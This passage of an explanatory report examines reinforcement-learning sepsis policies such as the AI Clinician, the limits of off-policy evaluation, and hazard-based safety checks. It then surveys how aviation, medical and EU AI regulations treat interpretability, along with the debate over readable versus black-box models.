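Other parts of the critique were weaker. Jeter and colleagues did not reproduce the original model but built their own from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. They also highlighted their model's recommendations for a single patient, and Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that one unusual case from a different model proves little.

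### What the records leave out

Even with enough matching patients, the estimate can be wrong if doctors acted on something the record does not contain. Take 2,000 patients who look identical in the record. At the bedside, half of them look very ill, and doctors give a drug to 90 per cent of these but to only 10 per cent of the others. Suppose the drug reduces the risk of death in both groups:

| Patients | Died with the drug | Died without the drug |
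|---|---|---|
| Look very ill | 270 of 900 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Look less ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

Off-policy evaluation uses only the last row. It estimates mortality at 27.5 per cent if everyone gets the drug and 13 per cent if nobody does. The true figures are 17.5 and 25 per cent, so the method would rank the policy with more deaths as better. More records of the same kind would make the method's estimates more precise but would not correct them.

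*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019) advises readers of reinforcement learning studies in healthcare to ask first whether the AI had access to every variable that influenced the doctors, such as a patient's heart condition and what happened over the last 24 hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* adds that hospitals do not record the fluid patients lose through breathing and sweating, so software may recommend more fluid when any doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

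Hidden causes also make the AI Clinician's advice hard to interpret. Palmer and colleagues (2019) note that it is difficult to tell whether giving less fluid would improve outcomes or whether patients who received less did better for other reasons.

The same problem affects the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations. If a useless policy always recommended a very low dose, regardless of the patient's condition, the patients whose doses matched it would mostly be those who needed little treatment, and those furthest from it would be the sickest, on the highest doses. Mortality would then rise with distance from the recommended dose.

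Analysts' choices are a separate source of error. The AI Clinician works in four-hour steps, which Komorowski and colleagues accept is coarse, since blood pressure can collapse in minutes. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* studies how sensitive a deep reinforcement learning policy for treating sepsis is to such choices. It points out that medical experts can judge the likely effect of hidden causes more easily than the effect of errors introduced in preparing the data.

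### Clinical hazards as properties

A safety study can avoid some of these problems by examining what the policy recommends instead of estimating how many patients would survive. Festor, Jia and colleagues worked with clinical experts to define four hazards in the AI Clinician's task (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, 2022). Each hazard is a combination of measurements and doses that a program can check. The last column of the table shows how often doctors made the hazardous decision when a patient was in the situation described. Blood pressures are averages over the heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury.

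| Situation | Hazardous decision | Doctors' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure 55 or less, and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Blood pressure 75 or more, high pressure in the central veins, and over 10 litres of fluid already retained | Highest fluid dose | 37.4% |

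Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made one of these hazardous decisions 21,489 times, and the original AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times. Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, which reduced the number to 18,929, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors made.

This improvement is useful but far from a guarantee, because a penalty discourages hazardous decisions without forbidding them. A shield that blocked all four combinations would reduce the number to zero without retraining.

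Festor and colleagues counted violations on recorded patients but did not try to prove that none could occur elsewhere. Such a proof would be easy to attempt for a policy stored as a table. Each of the 750 states covers a many-sided region of possible measurements, so for each state with a hazardous dose, a verifier could solve a small linear program to check whether the region includes the dangerous blood pressures. It would probably find many violations, some of them in combinations of measurements that no living patient has. The proof would be more informative about whether the policy can ever go wrong, but the count on real records is a better measure of how often it does.

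Strict rules would also be wrong for some patients. Doctors may keep blood pressure high after a type of bleeding around the brain, or leave low pressure untreated in a dying patient. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, which uses the AI Clinician as its example, adds that a single blood pressure target no longer seems appropriate in sepsis. A shield would need exceptions, and the record would have to contain the information that justifies them.

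The study's value estimates are another reason for caution. Off-policy evaluation gave the original policy 99.5 points and the doctors 0. If the scale is the same as in 2018, 99.5 means that fewer than one patient in 300 would die under the policy. The counts of hazardous recommendations are more trustworthy because they do not depend on estimating what would have happened to patients under different treatment.

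### Newer studies and the need for a trial

Researchers still use off-policy evaluation for sepsis. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applies weighted importance sampling to the records of 6,928 patients held out from training. It resamples them 10,000 times to obtain a confidence interval, but resampling cannot reveal a bias that all the records share.

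A randomised trial would deal with hidden causes, because chance would decide which patients received the policy's advice. However, it would need about 12,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 20 to 18 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective and suited to generating hypotheses. According to the review, such systems are acceptable as advisers, but stronger evidence is needed before any of them acts unsupervised.

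Supervision is also difficult because of what *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* calls the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A policy can improve on current practice only by recommending something doctors would not have done, but harmful advice looks unfamiliar too. Doctors who reject all surprising advice lose the policy's benefit, but accepting it all would let harmful advice through. The study gave doctors safe and unsafe advice in a physical simulation. Because there is no agreed right answer in sepsis treatment, an independent panel had to confirm which advice was safe.

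### Proofs about a simulated patient

The AI Clinician's MDP has only 750 states, so a probabilistic model checker could compute the exact risk of death under any policy in seconds. The result would be proven for the model, but whether it applied to a hospital's patients would depend on how accurate the transition probabilities were.

Komorowski and colleagues checked these probabilities by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The model predicted 22.47 per cent mortality, and the actual figure was 22.5 per cent. The agreement is close, but it tests the model only on the kind of treatment it was fitted to. A proof about a new policy depends on the probabilities for actions that doctors seldom chose.

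There is little data on some of the actions that the AI Clinician recommends. The training set contains about 197,000 four-hour periods, or roughly 260 per state. In 237 of the 750 states, no more than 5 per cent of patients received the recommended action, which is at most about 13 patients in an average state. Even if none of 13 patients got worse, the true risk of getting worse could still be about 20 per cent. Dynamic programming makes this problem worse because it picks the action with the best estimated outcome, and an action can look best because a few patients were lucky.

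Aircraft models have errors too, but engineers can measure them by flying the aircraft and add a margin for them to the proof. Nobody can try random doses on patients to find the equivalent margin, and Festor and colleagues say that sepsis has no high-performance simulator in which to explore safety limits. A more detailed simulator such as DiagGym does not solve this problem, because it also learns from what doctors chose to do.

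A verifier can prove some properties of a policy without a model of the patient. For example, it can prove that a policy never exceeds a maximum dose, never recommends the highest vasopressor dose when blood pressure is above 95, or never diagnoses lupus on fewer than 10 points. It can also prove that a policy always reaches a diagnosis within a set number of tests, by allowing for every possible result at each step. These proofs do not show that the diagnosis will be right or that the patient will survive.

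## Which fields require interpretability, and is the requirement justified?

A regulator deciding whether to approve a policy will rarely have proof that it treats patients or manages traffic well. Many people think the regulator should at least insist on knowing why the policy acts as it does. Several laws and guidelines include such a requirement, but its meaning varies among them.

Suppose a company sells software that recommends vasopressor doses for sepsis patients. A regulator could make three different demands:

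- **Readability.** A person can read the rule that produces the dose, such as "if blood pressure is below 62 and lactate is above 4, give dose level 3". A small decision tree meets this demand, but a neural network does not.
- **Explanation.** The doctor gets enough information to understand and question each recommendation. A neural network can meet this demand if the software also shows which measurements influenced the dose and how reliable the network is for such patients.
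- **Traceability.** The company can connect the software's behaviour to written requirements. For example, it can show which clinical guideline sets the maximum dose and which part of the software enforces it.

Software can meet one of these demands and fail another. A decision tree trained on hospital records is readable, but its threshold of 62 comes from the data rather than a written requirement. With a neural network behind a shield, the company can trace the maximum dose to a requirement even though the network is unreadable.

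### What the rules ask for

The main European aviation text is the *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, 2024) by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA has since published a formal proposal for new rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies federal device law, and the EU has its Medical Device Regulation. The EU's AI Act adds general duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

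The table also includes UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping in cars, the railway software standard EN 50128 with its successor EN 50716, and a 2024 paper by three nuclear regulators.

| Field | Text | Main demand | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | EASA's Concept Paper | Explanations suited to each audience, and evidence about training | Guidance |
| Aviation, EU | NPA 2025-07 | AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Proposal |
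| Aviation, US | Existing software standards | Traceability | Established route to approval, with AI handled case by case |
| Medicine, US | Federal device law | Doctors can review the basis of the advice | Binding, but only as a condition for avoiding device regulation |
| Medicine, EU | Medical Device Regulation | Reliable, verified and validated software | Binding |
| High-risk AI, EU | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Users can interpret and override the output | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
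| Decisions about individuals, EU | AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for the person affected | Limited to listed uses |
| Road vehicles | UN Regulation 157 | Safety documentation and recorded data | Binding in countries that apply it |
| Railways, Europe | EN 50128 and EN 50716 | Traceability | Technical standards |
| Nuclear plants | Joint regulators' paper | Shared principles for AI | None |
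| Power grids, EU | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Users can interpret and override the output | Binding from December 2027 |

None of these texts says that a safety-critical policy must be readable. They mostly demand explanation, traceability or evidence of performance.

### Aviation

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI system produces its results. Which information is relevant depends on the audience. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators want details of how the model works internally, while pilots and controllers need information that helps them with their current task.

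For the technical audience, a company seeking approval should list who needs explanations and why, and document its methods for producing them. These methods may explain the whole model or a single output, and EASA's examples include saliency maps. A black-box network could therefore meet this objective with post-hoc explanations, although saliency maps can make a faulty policy look sensible. EASA calls its examples illustrative and expects them to change with research.

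The system should also report a confidence level for each output and record enough data for investigators to reconstruct an accident. On an aircraft, that means storing the policy's inputs and outputs in memory that survives a crash. Investigators who also had the network's weights could rerun it and find which changes to its inputs would have changed its advice.

How much a pilot or controller needs to know depends on how much the system decides:

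- **Level 1A** systems improve the information people already use, for example by predicting climbs more accurately for a tool that detects conflicts. EASA asks for no new explanations here.
- **Level 1B** systems recommend an action, such as a diversion route. The user needs an explanation to decide whether to follow it.
- **Level 2** systems can act by themselves while a person supervises and can override them.
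- **Level 3** systems have full authority, with remote supervision or none.

Explanations for users become more important up to Level 2. But at the top of Level 3 there is no user to read them and catch a mistake in time, so safety depends on verification, automatic safeguards and what engineers learn from the recorded data.

EASA does not let explanation replace verification at any level. It first requires learning assurance, which is planned work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model performs well on new data. "Without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical," the Concept Paper says. EASA also accepts that this work may not reveal enough about a complex network's inner workings. The company may then have to reduce the remaining risk another way, and a shield or an independent backup would be a natural choice.

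EASA also limits how much may depend on a learned model. Aviation engineers give each piece of software an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. For now, EASA will accept models trained by supervised learning only at level C or below, and models trained by unsupervised learning (on data without labels) only at level D. Air traffic software has similar limits on its own scale. These limits apply to both readable decision trees and neural networks, so making a model easier to read does not exempt it.

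### Where reinforcement learning stands in aviation

Issue 02 of the Concept Paper leaves reinforcement learning to a later update. Engineers trained the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks by supervised learning to imitate a table, so networks made that way fall within the paper's technical scope. Oddly, a network with the same inputs and outputs would fall outside it if they had used reinforcement learning instead.

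The paper also has objectives for surrogate models, which approximate a slower and more detailed model. The company should establish how accurate the original model is and deal with the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces. EASA mainly has physical simulations in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a network that compresses an advisory table. It would also apply to a decision tree that imitates a neural policy trained by reinforcement learning, except that the paper doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't cover the original policy.

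EASA's NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, also omits reinforcement learning. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning in Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and EASA will add reinforcement learning later. In AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA says it aims for systems that are "technically reliable and operationally understandable".

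The NPA sets out general standards, and a second NPA is supposed to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace gave its date as 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September 2026 that EASA had not yet published the second proposal or its responses to comments on the first. EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations on air traffic management and controller licensing among those the agency intends to amend.

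In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of its Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. The draft covers reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. A company seeking approval for a reinforcement learning policy therefore has draft guidance to work from, but no settled European rules.

The objectives in EASA's guidance can bind one company before they become law, while remaining advice for everyone else. EASA reports that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design with new features that the ordinary rules don't cover.

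The US FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024, but unlike EASA, it is working out what evidence it needs from the particular applications companies submit. The two regulators do cooperate, and the FAA was in the group that helped EASA develop its NPA, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

### Can learned behaviour be traced to requirements?

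Of the three demands, traceability is the hardest for a neural network to meet and the one aviation has relied on longest. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that DO-178, the standard for airborne software, is insufficient for AI because data, rather than requirements, now drive much of the development.

EASA (2026) makes a similar concession in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. In conventional development, engineers break each requirement for the whole system into smaller ones for its parts. EASA says these smaller requirements may not fully describe how a learned model behaves. It addresses this by keeping written requirements for the system and asking for evidence about the data, training and testing of the learned part.

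This is a weaker form of traceability, because an auditor can trace a requirement to the training data but not to particular weights. Proofs about the finished network can restore part of the link.

EASA's paper also suggests that an organisation can avoid much of this work if it independently verifies everything an AI tool produces, because the tool itself may then not need approval. A network that proposes flight schedules could qualify if a conventional program checked each schedule in full. The same reasoning supports shields, although EASA applies it to tools, not to policies that control aircraft.

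The Concept Paper notes that European certification rules already require flight decks to be designed around what crews can understand and do, but that no equivalent rule covers all air traffic management equipment. A duty to explain an AI tool's advice to air traffic controllers would therefore be largely new.

### Medicine

US law comes closest to rewarding interpretable software. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

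A black-box policy can still reach the market, but it counts as a device, so the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor interpreting them. The main evidence was a trial with 900 patients, not a readable rule. Because IDx-DR analyses images, no explanation could have exempted it from regulation as a device.

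Even the exemption doesn't strictly require a readable model. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommends describing the algorithm's logic, data and validation in plain language, which is closer to asking for an explanation than for a readable model. The guidance also treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, because a doctor in an emergency may have no time to review the reasons for the alarm.

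The FDA relaxed the guidance in January 2026. It now generally won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions. The change would be little help to a sepsis dosing policy, because doctors disagree about the right dose.

Under the exemption, a decision tree with badly chosen thresholds might avoid FDA review because doctors can read it, while a well-tested network would have to be reviewed. This makes sense only if doctors who can review the basis of a recommendation usually notice when the recommendation is wrong.

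The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no such exemption. It requires software to perform reliably and repeatably, and developers to verify and validate it. Software that informs treatment goes into the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death, so a sepsis dosing policy would face the strictest assessment whether or not doctors could read it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires that the people supervising a system can understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, and override it. Both articles concern what users can do with the output, so a neural network could comply if its makers supplied suitable information and controls.

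EU amendments adopted in June 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026). Medical devices belong to the second group under the original Act. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed that device law take precedence over the Act's direct duties, much as aviation law already does.

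Aviation has this precedence because Article 108 requires the EU to take Articles 13 and 14 into account when it writes aviation rules, although they don't apply to aircraft directly. That is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the part of the Act that contains them. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the same articles beside EASA's ethical objectives, one of which concerns the risk that people lose their skills. A controller who has lost the skill to separate aircraft can't use an override well, even with a clear explanation.

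Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to an explanation of what part an AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. But this right covers only the uses listed in an annex, such as emergency triage. A treatment policy that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list, so a sepsis patient could not use Article 86 to ask why the policy recommended a dose.

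EU data protection law may help people affected by fully automated decisions. In a 2025 credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. So a model that an engineer can read may still need a separate explanation for the person it affects.

### Roads, railways, nuclear plants and power grids

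UN Regulation 157 requires carmakers to document why their automated lane-keeping system is safe. The car must also record events such as when the system was switched on and when it asked the driver to take over. These rules help investigators reconstruct a crash, but they don't require the driving policy to be interpretable. As with aircraft, the AI Act applies to cars and trains indirectly, through Articles 106, 107 and 109.

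EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, called for railway developers to trace safety software from its requirements to its tests. It also advised against using AI to correct software faults at any of its four safety levels. This advice covered only that technique and did not ban learned policies.

The joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US is meant to help developers and creates no new duties. The AI Act lists safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk, so Articles 13 and 14 will apply to them directly. The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover such infrastructure, so a household that lost power could not use that article to demand one.

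### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues for a stronger requirement than any of these rules contain. Her argument has roughly this form:

1. When a decision is important, people need to be able to check the model's reasons.
2. A post-hoc explanation is not a reliable way to check them.
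3. A readable model that performs about as well usually exists.
4. Developers should therefore use the readable model.

She supports premise 2 by arguing that if an explanation always matched the black box, people could use the explanation to make the decisions and wouldn't need the black box. If it matches only 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and a user can't tell which ones.

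For premise 3, Rudin points to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model with a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately. She claims that simple models often predict about as accurately as complex ones when the inputs are well-chosen quantities with clear meanings.

Laboratory values and distances between aircraft are inputs of that kind, but the evidence that interpretable policies perform as well as neural ones is mixed. Small decision trees matched neural policies on simple control tasks but lost about half the reward on some simulated robots. Rudin's main examples are also single predictions, where small errors can't build up from one decision to the next.

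The best-known medical example supports both Rudin and her critics. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A rule learned from the records linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The risk was lower because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

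The researchers found the fault because one of their models was readable. They rejected a more accurate neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, along with others nobody could see. The readable model had learned the fault too, and its readability helped only because someone with medical knowledge read the rule and objected. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that came close to the accuracy of the best black boxes, which is evidence for premise 3.

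### London's objection

Alex John London rejects premise 1 in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps. Evidence that these treatments work justifies their use. London argues that regulators should judge AI in the same way and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of more accurate systems.

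Explanations that were convincing and easy to understand have also misled doctors. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so it seemed obvious that drugs that suppress those beats would save lives. A large US trial tested two of these drugs in the late 1980s, and they more than doubled the death rate. In the results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took them had died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

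London's argument is a good reason to put evidence before explanations, but it supports only policies that have that evidence. Aspirin has been through many randomised trials, while the case for the AI Clinician rests on off-policy evaluation. A policy is also harder to test than a drug. A drug trial usually tests one or a few doses, whereas a policy may recommend hundreds of combinations, some of them to only a handful of patients in the trial. A good average result could therefore hide a harmful recommendation for a rare kind of patient, which reading the policy might reveal.

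### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept premise 2 but draw a different conclusion. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), they argue that explanations of single decisions can give doctors false confidence. A doctor who sees part of a lung highlighted on a heat map tends to assume that the network found what a doctor would look for there. They recommend thorough validation on different groups of patients instead, though they still consider explanations useful to developers looking for faults.

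Experiments mostly support their doubts. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Without help, they were right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows how much AI advice changed that figure.

| AI advice | Without explanation | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
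| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which gave clinicians a chance to notice that something was wrong. Most of the harm remained, and the small improvement from adding the maps could be due to chance. This row is more important for a safety requirement because the explanation is supposed to protect patients when the model is wrong.

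Two studies examined AI advice for treating sepsis. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe fluids and vasopressors. AI advice changed their prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians use a system that explained its recommendations. The explanations generally made the clinicians more confident in the AI. The clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, so counting how often they accept advice leaves out much of how they use it. Neither study shows that explanations helped clinicians reject harmful doses.

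EASA's Concept Paper observes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not make the user trust the system more. A good explanation raises trust when the advice is right and lowers it when the advice is wrong, so a study that reports only higher confidence doesn't show whether the explanation was good.

A user who can read a model may still miss its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict the prices of flats with help from a model. People who could see a simple model's calculation were better at working out what it would predict, but worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake about an unusual flat, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were not experts and little was at stake, so the result may not carry over to doctors or controllers.

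### When is the requirement justified?

These experiments tested people who had to make one decision at a time, often quickly. Specialists, by contrast, found the asthma rule by studying a whole model before anyone used it. The evidence therefore better supports reading a policy before approval as a safety measure than explaining each decision to a busy user. This is also a reason to doubt the US exemption, which relies on doctors to review the software's advice as they use it.

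Requiring a readable policy in every case would still go too far. Suppose that 18 per cent of patients die under a neural policy and 19 per cent under the best readable one. For every 10,000 patients, 100 more would die under the readable policy. It would be the better choice only if reading it prevented more than 100 deaths per 10,000 patients from faults not reflected in the 18 per cent figure.

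Rudin suggests banning a black box only where a readable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she suggests requiring companies that sell black boxes to report how well readable models do on the same task. The weaker rule seems justified in both aviation and medicine, because it would take little effort to follow and would show how often choosing a readable model means accepting worse performance.

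A difference in performance should count for more when it can be measured reliably. In collision avoidance, engineers can run a decision tree and a neural network through the same millions of simulated encounters and verify both. If the network is clearly safer, they have a good reason to use it. In sepsis treatment, estimates from hospital records are so uncertain that a network's apparent lead of one percentage point may not exist. Without a trial, that lead is a poor reason to give up a policy that doctors can read and criticise before it is used on a patient.

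Patients may also deserve an explanation whether or not it helps catch errors. They need to know the main reasons for a decision before they consent to a risky treatment or challenge the decision. A doctor can often give those reasons by explaining the treatment and the evidence for it, even when nobody can interpret the network that suggested it.
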